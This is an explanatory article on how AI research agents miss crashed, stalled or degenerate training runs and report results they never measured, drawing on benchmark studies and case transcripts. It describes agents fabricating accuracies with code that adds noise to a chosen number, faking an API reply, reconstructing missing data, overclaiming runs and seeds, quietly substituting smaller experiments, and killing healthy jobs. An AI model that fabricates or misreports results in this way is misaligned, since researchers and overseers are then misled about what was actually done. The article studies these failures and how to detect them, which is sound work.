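# AI research agents that miss failed training runs and report results they did not measure

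## How an agent runs an experiment, and where a false result can enter

An AI research agent is a language model that carries out machine learning experiments through tools such as a command line. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to try next, often for many hours, and then writes up its findings. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and standing instructions is called a scaffold or harness. These agents sometimes mistake a run that crashed or learned nothing for a working one, or report a number that no experiment measured. Strong models do this too. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine frontier agents write 135 research papers, and most failed a check of whether the text matched the work behind it.

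### A training run

A machine learning model is a large set of adjustable numbers. A training script shows the model a small batch of examples, measures how wrong its answers are (the loss), shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each repetition is a step. A run is one execution of the script, and it produces an execution log, which consists of the text and files the script wrote, including error messages and measured values. People judge the model mainly by its score on a test set, a set of examples it never trained on. For a classifier, this score is usually accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. The score means little without a baseline, which is the score of an existing method on the same test.

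In an invented example, a classifier sorts photographs into ten equally common categories. The existing version trains for 10,000 steps and reaches an accuracy of 0.81, where guessing would give 0.10. An agent must test whether accuracy improves with a new learning-rate schedule, a rule for how large the changes to the model's weights are at each point in training.

Real agents run experiments in a fixed cycle. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) left a single agent to redesign an image-recognition model over about ten weeks. In each cycle, the agent reads its research log, proposes a change to one variable, edits the code, records its reasons and the compute budget, submits a job to a shared cluster and ends its turn. It resumes when the job leaves the queue, extracts the metric from the training log and compares it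 with the best result so far. It keeps the change if the metric improved and reverts it if not. The agent submitted about 150 jobs. About 130 ran for five minutes or more, with a median of about two and a half hours and a maximum of six days.

AutoResearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, does the same thing with experiments of around five minutes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes AutoResearch's success to a "scalar and unambiguous" signal, which is whether the validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) fell. Whether the number fell is unambiguous, but what that means depends on whether the number came from a healthy run of the intended experiment.

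### From the script to the report

An error can enter before anything has run. Suppose the agent puts the new schedule behind a configuration option but misspells the option in the launch command, and the script ignores options it does not recognise. The model trains normally with the old schedule, and the run ends at about 0.81. The agent concludes that the new schedule makes no difference, although it never tested it. Nothing in the log looks like an error. A mistake in the evaluation code can instead produce a false improvement. For example, the score will probably be too high if the script measures accuracy on the training images.

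Next the agent launches the job, which may crash within seconds because the graphics card runs out of memory or a library is missing. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) points out that an experiment can fail because of the training environment, the dependencies or the harness, even if the model is sound. An agent that overlooks this ends up with a false negative. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, describes an agent that concluded a method "doesn't scale" after an out-of-memory error. The error came from one large matrix that the code didn't need to build, and without it the method clearly beat the baseline.

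An agent like Safdar and Saadeldin's waits for its job to leave the cluster's queue before it continues. A job leaves the queue when it finishes, but also when the cluster kills it. Suppose the cluster kills the classifier's job at step 6,200 for exceeding its time limit. The last evaluation, at step 6,000, gave an accuracy of 0.74.

How an agent interprets a run depends on how it reads the log. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) has written rules for its agent, which must send all output to a file and search the file for the line that begins with the metric's name. If the search finds nothing, the agent treats the run as a crash and reads the last 50 lines to find the cause. It also treats a run of more than 30 minutes as a crash. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), in which coding agents build medical models, has nearly the same rules. Under these rules,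 the agent searches the file instead of reading it because the full output would flood its context, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once.

These rules catch a run that dies before it prints a score, but they can miss the killed run above. If the classifier's script prints its accuracy every 1,000 steps, the search finds six lines, the last of which reads 0.74. Because the search is not empty, an agent following the rule concludes that the run did not crash. It then records 0.74 as the result, unless the time limit in its instructions catches the job.

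The search also fails to detect a run that finishes without learning. If the learning rate is too high, the loss can become "not a number" after a few hundred steps. The model is useless from then on, but the script may well continue to step 10,000 and print an accuracy of 0.10. A less obvious failure is a loss that stays near 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, for the whole run. A model that gives all ten categories equal probability has this loss. An agent that pulls only one line from the log will miss both problems, which are easy to see in the loss curve.

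The agent then compares its result with a baseline, and a poor baseline can make the result look better than it is. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 attempts by agents at 100 research tasks in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. In one attempt, the agent reported that a simple, interpretable model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load beat a neural network by 22.4%. The arithmetic was right, but the network had barely trained. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, while the agent itself noted that over 60% is typical. A difference between two scores can also be due to chance. With 2,000 test images, an accuracy near 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.009, so a single run at 0.82 is hardly evidence of an improvement. If the agent works in a loop, keeping changes that raise the score and reverting the rest, a false 0.84 also affects later work because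 it becomes the score that the next experiment has to beat.

The agent writes its report last. By then it may have results from dozens of runs, and it can copy a number from the wrong one even if every run was sound. It can also report a number that no run produced. In *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, some agents hit errors in their simulations and then filled the required output files with hard-coded values or hand-fitted curves. The files had the right format, so the substitution was hard to spot from the files alone.

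### Five kinds of error

| Term | Meaning | Example from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate run | A run that finishes but learned or tested nothing useful | The loss turns into "not a number" at step 300, and the run ends with an accuracy of 0.10 |
| Undetected failure | A crashed, stalled, timed-out or degenerate run that the agent treats as working | The cluster kills the job at step 6,200, and the agent records 0.74 as the final accuracy |
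| Fabricated result | A reported number or finding that no run produced | The job dies at launch, and the report gives an accuracy of 0.84 anyway |
| Misattributed result | A number that some run did produce, reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run | The classifier scores 0.84 on its training images, and the report gives this as test accuracy |
| Overclaiming | Reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do | The report describes an average over five runs, and the agent launched one |

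A degenerate run does not by itself introduce a false result, because the agent may notice that the loss diverged and lower the learning rate. The other categories can overlap. For example, a report of "0.74 after 10,000 steps" rests on an undetected failure and also misattributes the number, which comes from step 6,000.

These problems need to be kept apart because they have different causes and no single check finds them all. An undetected failure happens when the agent does not check whether the run worked. A program can catch many such cases without opening the report, by comparing the last step in the log with the planned 10,000 or the accuracy with chance. Searching the run's files for a fabricated 0.84 finds nothing. The same search finds a misattributed 0.84, but in a file about something else, so detecting the error requires provenance, the traceable link from a reported number to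 the run that produced it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) separates fabricated from misattributed numbers on these grounds, and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers in its sample were real values from the wrong place. It recommends more routine remedies for misattribution than for fabrication, such as reports that pull their figures from result files so that the agent never retypes them.

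A paper can also overstate how much work the agent did. Of the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined, one claimed 400 passes through the training data, but the logs show 320. Another claimed ten random seeds (repeats of an experiment with different random choices), but the agent ran nine. To find errors like these, a reviewer has to compare the paper's description of the work with the log of what the agent executed.

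Papers use these terms differently. Fei and colleagues use "overclaiming" for exaggerated findings that conceal negative results, and put claims of work that was never done in other categories. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) has a large category for overstated success, which includes an agent that said a program started correctly after a test that never used the program's actual services. Rates from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking what each paper counted.

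### The record and the question of intent

All of these definitions compare a report with a record. Most studies don't try to determine whether the agent meant to mislead, which is much harder. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues' annotators could find no source for a number in an agent's files, they labelled it "not found" rather than fabricated, because the agent may have computed the value without saving it.

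*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies a related problem. An overclaim is a false statement an agent makes about its own actions when the tool records that contradict it are already in its context. The term "hallucination" usually refers to false statements about the world or about material the model received. The agents in the study were not pressured or instructed to lie, so that cannot explain their overclaims. Other possible explanations are that an agent loses track of a long transcript or writes what reports of this type normally contain.

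Even an explicit admission in the transcript may not show that an agent knowingly misreported a result. In the heating and cooling case, the agent wrote in its own review section that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4%. An agent trying to deceive readers would be unlikely to include the refutation in the same document. Fei and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the agent diagnosed the problem correctly but nothing in the system required it to change the report.

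The agent's intent makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether the new schedule works, because the reported 0.84 is wrong either way. Intent does matter to whoever has to fix the agent, since better record-keeping would do little about a model that misreports on purpose.

### Verifiers and LLM judges

Whether a false report affects an agent's score depends on how the work is graded. A verifier is a program that measures the submitted artefact itself, without using the agent's report. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses a verifier. The benchmark contains the code of five conference papers from 2025 with each paper's own method removed, and agents try to beat the remaining baselines. A grader *g* runs the original papers' evaluation scripts on the final state of the agent's working folder, *s*, to compute the scores: *v* = *g*(*s*).

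In the classifier example, the agent hands over the trained model, and the verifier runs it on the test images and gets 0.79. The score is 0.79 whether the agent's report gives 0.79 or 0.84. A false report therefore can't change the score, but the benchmark's results also don't show that the report was false. An agent could rank high on such a benchmark and still report its own experiments unreliably. Garikaparthi and colleagues do use a separate agent to inspect the logs, commit histories and file changes, but mainly to find attempts to game the score, such as edits to the grading scripts.

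*Into the Unknown* gives agents 15 open-ended problems, which scientists proposed as follow-up studies to existing papers and which were, to their knowledge, unpublished. There are no reference answers to check the results against, and about half of the problems have no single metric to optimise. The agent submits a paper, its code and its execution logs. Readers learn the result from the paper, so a false number in it gives them a false result.

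Lee and colleagues therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work against a rubric. They use two rubrics, each a long list of specific questions. One covers the science and the other covers integrity, with questions such as whether the numbers in the paper trace to an entry in the logs. The judge grades each submission four times, and a question counts as passed only if it passes in at least three gradings.

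LLM judges also make mistakes, and how well they do depends a lot on which files they can open. Fei and colleagues compared two judge designs with human experts on 50 of the agents' attempts. A judge that read only the transcript, in a single call, found 63.5% of the failure patterns that the experts had marked. A judge that could also open the code, data and logs, and run code, found 80.7%. The second judge also followed a stricter procedure, so access to the files may not explain the whole gap, but a reader who never opens a log file won't notice when a report contradicts it.

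Pass rates from an LLM judge also depend partly on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-graded 30 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions with a different model in a different harness, 12 passed the integrity check, compared with 6 under the original judge.

Outside benchmarks, a reader often cannot compare an agent's report with the record of its run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 working systems and found that 83% had public code, while 38% had made public the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A reader with only the code can repeat the experiment but cannot see what happened in the original run.

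## How agents miss runs that have crashed, stalled or learned nothing

An agent can inspect its own experiment far more closely than a later reader can, because it controls the machine that holds the process, the log and the output files. But a training run often lasts hours, and the agent follows it through short commands that each return a few lines. From those lines it has to work out whether the run is still going and whether the model is learning. Most of the usual signs can look normal even when a run has failed, and some suggest a problem in a healthy run.

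### Stalled jobs in ResearchGym

Some of the best-documented cases come from ResearchGym, the benchmark in which agents try to beat the baselines of five recent conference papers. The five tasks are teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, splitting materials-science text into units a model can process, matching images to captions, explaining a model's predictions on time series, and choosing which past experience a simulated robot should learn from. Together they contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the same method to another dataset or setting.

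Garikaparthi and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-5 three attempts at each task, with one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. The agent beat the strongest baseline in 1 of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its one success was on a time-series task, where it scored 0.589 on one of the two main measures, against 0.463 for the published method, but stayed below the baseline on the other.

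A lack of ideas or time doesn't seem to explain these failures. When the researchers gave the agent the core idea of the withheld method, it built working versions for two tasks but still scored below the baselines. When they gave it another 12 hours and $10, it used them mostly for retries.

The researchers also tested two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, and studied more than 35 attempts in all. Their "Blind Spots" section describes agents that kept watching jobs that had silently failed. In the simulated robot task, an agent started a training job and repeatedly asked for the end of its log. Each request returned the same notice that training was starting. The agent sent more than 55 monitoring messages over more than ten minutes. That is not long for a job to start up, but the agent did not investigate or notice that the job had stalled.

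In the image-matching task, an agent saw an error trace at message 145 and kept polling without diagnosing it. An identical trace appeared at message 167.

Claude Code missed a crashed training run on the continual-learning task, even though it noticed that the log file had stopped changing. The file was last updated at 12:57, when it was 10,682 bytes. The agent checked it at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and saw the same time and size each time. It wrote, "The log file timestamp is stuck at 12:57." But it reasoned that training had probably moved on to the next random seed, because memory use had risen to about 20 GB, and that "The file may be buffered."

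Garikaparthi and colleagues call this pattern recurring but don't report how often it occurs, and the models are from 2025. The cases do show that capable agents can make these mistakes.

### Exit codes and error messages

When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code to the operating system. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure.

Suppose an agent starts the photograph classifier with `python train.py 2>&1 | tee train.log`. The vertical bar is a pipe, which sends the script's output, including error messages, to `tee`, a program that displays the text and saves a copy. A library is missing, so the script crashes within a second with exit code 1. By default, however, the shell returns the exit code of the last program in the pipe. That program is `tee`, which ran successfully, so the whole command returns 0. A scaffold that checks only the exit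 code will mark the run as successful. In Bash, `set -o pipefail` makes the command return the script's exit code of 1 instead. Sending the output straight to a file with `>` also preserves the script's exit code.

Agents sometimes write commands that hide a failed test run. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix bugs in a project whose instruction file named a test folder that no longer existed. The test command in that file found no tests and exited with an error. Every run that used the command piped its output through `tail` or `head`, which keep only the last or first lines, so Claude Code recorded a success. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one of these piped calls ran no tests. Haiku also discarded the error text in 16 of its 38 runs on the old path. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check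 of its bug fix ran no tests, which never happened in the 40 runs where the instruction was correct.

The damage was small, though. Sonnet's output still contained a line showing that no tests had run, and 76 of the 78 runs that tried the old folder went on to run real tests. Almost all of them fixed the bug. The scaffold received a misleading exit code, but the agents mostly recovered by reading the text. The same problem would probably do more harm in a training run, because an agent that believes the launch succeeded may not look at the output again for an hour.

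An exit code of 0 can mislead even when the command contains no pipe. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 156 commands that normally ask the user a question, with their input closed so that no answer could arrive. Most scaffolds also run commands with input closed. In 18 cases the command returned 0 without doing its job. One of these was the interactive version of the delete command, which left the files in place. In *QuoteBench* (2026), between 23.4% and 47.0% of failed executions exited with 0, depending on the test condition. If an agent starts a job in the background, the exit code it gets back shows only whether the job launched.

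The absence of an error message is weak evidence that a run is working. When the operating system kills a process for using too much memory, the process usually ends before it can write an error trace, and a hung process has not yet raised an error. People make this mistake too. *GPUAlert* (2026) describes how a job can run out of memory and die in its third pass through the data, while its operator assumes it is training for the rest of a twelve-hour reservation.

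### Logs and results files

A log that has stopped growing suggests a dead run, but buffering can also be the cause, as the agent in the continual-learning case argued. When Python writes to a file, it normally collects several kilobytes of text before saving any of it. A script that prints one 60-character line a minute needs more than two hours to fill an 8-kilobyte buffer, and until then the log looks empty or frozen. The agent's mistake was to accept this explanation without testing it. A run that is still training usually leaves other traces, such as new checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Starting Python with the `-u` option turns the buffering off.

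Another ResearchGym agent made the opposite guess from the same kind of evidence. It used a tool for running jobs in parallel to start three training jobs, but their logs stayed empty. It took the empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled all three jobs after 52 minutes. The jobs may have been running normally or may have failed, since a log can be empty in either case. The agent's final score was 0.0 on all 11 seeds.

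A program can do part of this monitoring. *AgentX* (2026), a system that runs experiments on recommender systems, checks the end of the log by recording its size and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the text does. If the log stalls, the system retries the job once. This check would have caught the file stuck at 10,682 bytes. It would also flag a healthy run with buffered output, unless it waits longer than the buffer takes to fill. If the script prints a step number, comparing that number at two times is a better check, because a log can also grow by repeating the same warning.

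An agent can also miss a crash because the results file from an earlier run is still there. Say the classifier's baseline run on Monday saved an accuracy of 0.81 in `metrics.json`. On Tuesday the agent launches the run with the new learning-rate schedule, and the run crashes at once. The agent opens `metrics.json`, finds 0.81 and concludes that the new schedule makes no difference. The file is in the right place and format, and the number is believable. The only visible sign of trouble is the file's Monday date, and the agent loses that if it copies the file before checking.

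The simplest defence is to delete old results before each launch and then, given what Yang and colleagues found about delete commands, confirm that they are gone. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for machine learning agents, uses roughly this approach. The agent saves each command's output with its exit code, copies the results of a successful iteration to a separate folder, and then deletes the results directory. Writing the run's identifier inside the results file also works, and the identifier stays with the file when it is copied.

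An agent can also report an old number in place of one it has just measured. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, has a category for agents that run the right experiment, miss the target, and then report a better number from a file that came with the code. Deleting the agent's own old results wouldn't prevent this, because the agent hasn't mistaken an old result for a new one.

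### Busy processors

Agents often check whether the GPU is busy, but a GPU can show full utilisation while a run is hung. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which human engineers trained a language model with about 33 billion parameters on 16 GPUs. The run looked normal for five hours, and the loss fell from 1.60 to about 0.68. At step 3,850 of 3,857, all 16 GPUs hung. They showed 100% utilisation and no error message for three hours, until an automatic timeout exposed the problem.

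The GPUs each trained on a separate share of the data and had to combine their results at every step. One share was slightly shorter than the rest, with 30,835 blocks of text compared with 30,888 in the longest. The GPU with the short share finished early and waited for the others to join it in saving the model, while the other fifteen waited for its contribution to the next training step, so none of them could continue.

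Utilisation stayed high because it measures only whether the GPU has some program scheduled on it. The software that GPUs use to exchange data waits by checking in a tight loop, as *Comprehensive Deadlock Prevention for GPU Collective Communication* (2023) explains, and this counts as being busy. Electrical power tracks real work much better:

| Power per GPU | Utilisation | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
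| 940–1,040 W | 100% on all GPUs | Normal training |
| About 575 W | 55–100%, uneven | GPUs waiting for data |
| About 190 W | 0% on the first GPU only | Saving a checkpoint, over within about two minutes |
| About 190 W | 0% on one GPU, 100% on the rest, with no recovery | Hung |
| About 135 W | 0% on all GPUs | Idle |

The wattages apply only to this type of GPU, but their order should hold more widely. The fault appears only when one share of the data runs out, so a short trial run would not have revealed it.

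Most of the agents discussed here use a single GPU, which cannot get stuck waiting for another. It can still run at 100% utilization while stuck in an endless loop, as Garikaparthi and colleagues point out. A busy GPU may also be doing the work far too slowly. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system in which a bug sent 70 million text encodings to one GPU, although several were available, and the job ran that way for over 10 hours.

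### Healthy runs that agents stop

An agent that is too quick to suspect a failure will kill good runs. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports several examples. The agents had to build software that analyses videos of fruit flies in seven stages, from tracking the flies' bodies to testing whether stimulating certain neurons changed how the flies walked. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in different scaffolds, with three trials for each combination of agent and task.

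In four instances, an agent stopped a training run after claiming it had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had. In the worst of these, the agent had started training in the background and found the output file empty. It then listed the running processes and saw 458:00 in the TIME column. It read this as 458 minutes, or 7.6 hours, and killed the job, which had been running for only 11 minutes.

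The column shows processor time, which adds up the time used on every core. The same line of output showed processor use of 4,273%, or about 43 cores working at once, so the agent could have corrected itself by dividing 458 minutes by 42.7, which gives just under 11 minutes. The standard `ps` command also has an option to print elapsed time directly.

Another agent was training a model to locate points on a fly's body. It stopped the run after three of the 25 planned epochs (passes through the training data) because it decided that the error had "plateaued" at about 6.6 pixels. The replacement model did worse in its first epoch, at 7.6 pixels, but the agent kept training it because such models sometimes need several epochs to settle. By the third epoch the error was down to about 5.0 pixels. The switch may have been a good one, but the agent had no basis for calling a plateau after three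 epochs, and it was less patient with the first model than with the second.

Some agents also accidentally terminated their own processes. In 2 of 27 Claude Code trials, the agent tried to stop one of its scripts by searching for the script's name among the running processes. The scaffold had started the agent with the entire task description on the command line, including the script's name, so the search matched the agent's own process and the trial ended. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw one similar case, in which an agent cleaning up duplicate jobs force-stopped every Python process on the machine, including its own.

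Bad information from outside can have the same effect. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), a false infrastructure notice led four of sixteen agents to abandon work that was running properly.

### Runs that finish but learn nothing

A training run can finish with a falling loss and still be worthless. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. The system found 61 problems across 13 combinations of model and training software. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning the run continued with no error and a falling loss.

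In one case, the code that loaded gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 expert sub-networks. The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched and nothing crashed. Training began at a loss of 17.08, whereas a correctly loaded model starts at 1.48. The loss then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training, which don't test the loss value itself.

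This fault is visible in the starting loss. The model chooses among roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of text), and spreading its probability evenly over all of them would give a loss of about 12.2. The damaged model's loss was higher than that, so it was doing worse than uniform guessing. By the same reasoning, an untrained version of the photograph classifier should start with a loss near 2.30.

The agent also needs to compare the final score with chance. For the classifier, chance is 0.10 only because the categories are equally common. If 70% of the photographs showed dogs, a model that always answered "dog" would score 0.70, so a score of 0.71 would be very weak evidence of learning. With equal categories and 2,000 test images, a score of 0.12 is about three standard errors above chance, which suggests that the model has learned something, but hardly anything useful.

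Before a long job, an agent can spend a minute or two checking that the model can overfit one batch. It trains the model on only, say, 32 photographs for a few hundred steps. A working classifier can memorise 32 images, so the loss should drop from about 2.30 to nearly zero. If it stays at 2.30, the model probably isn't receiving usable updates, and ten thousand steps on the full data won't help. The test doesn't detect wrong labels, because a model can memorise those just as easily.

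Repeating a run with different random seeds shows how much of a result is luck. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which is about training models to operate a screen, reports one update repeated with five seeds. The success rates were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, and the paper's most distinctive claim did not hold up across the repeated runs. An agent that ran only one seed could have judged the method useless or highly successful, depending on the seed.

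Evidence on whether agents run such tests unprompted is limited, and most of it comes from reading transcripts. Garikaparthi and colleagues list skipped sanity checks among the common failures, such as trying to improve a method before reproducing the baseline. In their clearest case, an agent tried to train the simulated robot partly on artificial experience from a generator. The generator never produced any, and the count of artificial examples was zero at every checkpoint. The agent still wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. Checking the count or comparing the scores would have exposed the problem.

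Agents sometimes run preliminary tests. In one of Horstmann and colleagues' transcripts, an agent first trained a very small network to see whether its approach was viable. Some systems build checks in rather than leaving them to the agent. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. It then repeats the agent's best result with new seeds and credits an improvement only if it clearly exceeds that noise.

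Researchers can also test an agent's conclusions by comparing them with what it concludes from noise. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) did this with research questions about 11 datasets. A single run could produce a "yes" on every dataset, but on six of them the answers failed at least one of the paper's two checks.

Amazon's system is more encouraging. A coding agent chooses and runs the checks, while a human reviewer approves its plans and confirms each problem. The rules for passing and failing are fixed in advance. Agents can evidently find silent faults when someone has already defined what counts as a correct run.

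### Why agents misread their runs

Agents miss failed runs partly because of how they wait. Scaffolds limit how long a single command may take. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex returned control to the agent after 10 seconds, and Claude Code moved a command to the background after 120. An agent therefore cannot start a six-hour run and wait for the command to return, so it checks on the run repeatedly. Session logs from six software developers contained 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was alive, which gives the same result for a healthy process and a hung one. Of the 81 commands that hit a time limit, 27 were waiting loops that the agents had written themselves.

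Polling may make agents worse at noticing failures, since dozens of near-identical replies could plausibly make a lack of change easy to overlook, but this is conjecture. The closest thing to a test is the version of ResearchGym with the tool for parallel jobs. With the tool, the average score fell from 39% of the published methods' scores to 13%, and the share of completed sub-tasks fell from 26.5% to 11.2%. But this version seems to have had only one attempt per task, and scores varied greatly between attempts even without the tool.

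Mehtiyev and colleagues showed that agents lose information when they truncate output, by recording the commands that hid the failures. The agents presumably did this to save space in their context. It is less clear that truncation leaves agents with lasting false beliefs, because nearly all the agents in the study recovered.

A poor sense of time is a natural explanation for the runs that agents killed early. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model observes tokens, not elapsed time, and *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents often fail to account for elapsed time in their decisions about tool use. A person who had started a job 11 minutes ago would not believe it had been running for 7.6 hours. Still, the link to the killed runs is an inference. The agent also misread a column that confuses many people, and a timestamp on every command might have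 prevented the error.

Transcripts show agents explaining warnings away, which may be the hardest cause to fix. Horstmann and colleagues sorted the occasions on which agents looked at images of their intermediate results, and one category was for agents that saw a real problem and dismissed it as harmless. In every task where agents looked at images, these cases, together with those where the image was misread or uninformative, outnumbered the cases that led to an improvement. In one trial, a bug made the pictures of flies visibly crooked. The agent blamed the wings and adjusted a filter. The pictures did not improve, but the agent judged them acceptable and went on to train its model.

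It is not known why agents do this. Garikaparthi and colleagues suspect that an agent commits to an approach early and then treats whatever follows as confirming it. They report that simple prompting did not fix the blind spots, and they recommend training agents to compare successive versions of a log.

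## How a failed experiment turns into an invented result

An agent can also misreport an experiment that it knows has failed. The invented result often starts as an attempt to repair the run.

### From a crash to a table of results

Suppose the photograph classifier's script stops because it can't download the photographs. The agent tries another address and another library, and neither works. It then adds a fallback that generates random pixels and labels if the photographs don't load. Programmers often do this to test the rest of their code, and nothing is wrong so far. But the classifier can't learn anything from random labels, so its accuracy comes out near 0.10. The agent then replaces the training step with code that makes up the accuracy, such as `accuracy = 0.84 + random_noise()` for the new schedule and the same line with 0.81 for the old one.

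The script exits with code 0. Because of the noise, the five "seeds" have slightly different accuracies, with a believable average and standard deviation. The script plots curves and saves `metrics.json`. The agent copies the averages into its summary, and the paper states that the new schedule raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.84 over five training runs.

An invented number is harder to detect when a script printed it than when the agent typed it into its report. A search of the files for 0.84 finds it in the script's output. Someone has to read the code to find out that the script never trained a model.

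An agent can legitimately use artificial data. It could train a classifier on generated images and measure its accuracy, as researchers often do openly. The result becomes false when the paper presents it as a result on photographs.

Fei and colleagues describe an agent that went through the last of these steps while combining published studies into a meta-analysis. When it tried to fetch the data from one source, it received a reply that the values were in tables stored as images, along with the statement "I cannot fabricate or estimate these numbers." The agent then wrote code that "reconstructed" the missing averages from an assumed baseline of about 2,800 grams and a few qualitative remarks. Standard formulas turned these averages into effect sizes, one of them "significantly negative" with a p-value of 0.047. The formulas work on any input, so the p-value looks as precise as one from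 real measurements. Some of the other inputs were genuine, and the agent labeled the step a reconstruction. Fei and colleagues note that invented results of this type were rare in their sample.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity in AI research systems, describes a case in which the agent disclosed less. The agent, built on the Qwen model, needed to call another company's model over the internet but had no access key. It wrote a fake reply in the right format, with a message identifier and usage statistics, and delivered an analysis as if the call had worked.

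A complete set of files is therefore weak evidence that the agent did the work. In *PRBench*, the best agent scored 92% for following instructions but only 21% for data accuracy. No agent fully reproduced any of the benchmark's 30 physics papers.

### MLR-Bench and the 80% figure

The best-known measurement of this behaviour comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which uses 201 research tasks from workshops at three large machine learning conferences. Each task describes a workshop's theme, from which an agent has to develop an idea, a proposal, an experiment and a paper. Six models wrote ideas and proposals for all 201 tasks. To keep the experiments manageable, the researchers hand-picked ten tasks, most of them about trustworthy AI. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran these experiments on a server with four graphics cards.

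An LLM judge with access to the code found that the reported results in 8 of the 10 tasks came from synthesized or placeholder data. On a scale of 1 to 10, the judge gave the work an average soundness score of 3.73, and human reviewers with experience at major conferences gave it 4.42.

The researchers checked the execution log for one paper and found that the agent had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead. A human reviewer had already doubted the paper because its R² values, which measure how much of the variation in the data a model explains, were unrealistic. The LLM judge had reached the same verdict from the code. In another paper, a reviewer noticed that random sampling scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. Clues like these reveal only carelessly invented results, and the judge found more cases than the human reviewers, who mainly read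 the papers.

The agent's prompt included the instruction "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data." But the agent also had to produce a script that ran without errors, figures that were not empty, and tables that compared the new method with every baseline. It could use a smaller subset of the data if the full set was too large, and it had to write a section on limitations. The prompt didn't cover what to do if the experiment could not be run at all.

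Alfaqeeh and colleagues, among others, cite the result as "about 80%" of inspected cases. That percentage comes from ten tasks that were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%. Anthropic has also replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet several times since. The study shows that one agent from early 2025 often invented results when its experiments failed, but it provides little evidence of how often current agents do so.

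The soundness score is also less reliable than it looks, because it averages two judge models that disagreed widely. For papers that o4-mini wrote around Claude Code's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had also run the experiments, gave 5.6. For papers from a system that didn't use Claude, Gemini gave an average of 5.0 and Claude gave 2.4. A judge that favours its own work would produce this pattern, but ten papers per system are too few to establish that.

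The other system was AI Scientist V2, a research agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Chen and colleagues had both judges look for specific errors in papers by this system and by their own agent, and human annotators then checked the evidence. Both systems faked results on more than half of the ten tasks, and on more than half they described methods that their code did not implement. Nearly all of AI Scientist V2's papers had both problems, so the behaviour was not peculiar to Claude Code.

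### Smaller experiments reported as the original

An agent can also produce a false result without inventing any numbers, by running a smaller or simpler experiment and reporting it as the one it was asked to run. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such substitutions in 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine learning methods. Their audit system, ABE-Ralph, found at least one problem in 17 of the 30 attempts.

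| Problem | Runs affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the experiment never ran | 16 | An image generator ran under 4 of 12 planned conditions |
| The agent silently changed the procedure | 6 | The agent left out the difficult training examples on which a search method depends |
| The core method or test was missing or replaced | 5 | The agent tested a language model on tasks of its own choosing, not the paper's |
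| The experiment was too small to show the method's advantage | 4 | With little data, a cut-down network beat the full one |
| Correct values had an unexpected name or file | 2 | The results file used "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |

Some runs had several problems, often with a common cause. In one, the agent had to test PEGASUS, a model for summarising text that owes its performance to extensive earlier training. The trained model failed to download, so the agent trained a new one from scratch, with three passes over 50,000 examples. The new model scored 32% below one competing model and 55% below another. The agent never tested the model that the original paper describes, but anyone who read only the scores would conclude that PEGASUS doesn't work.

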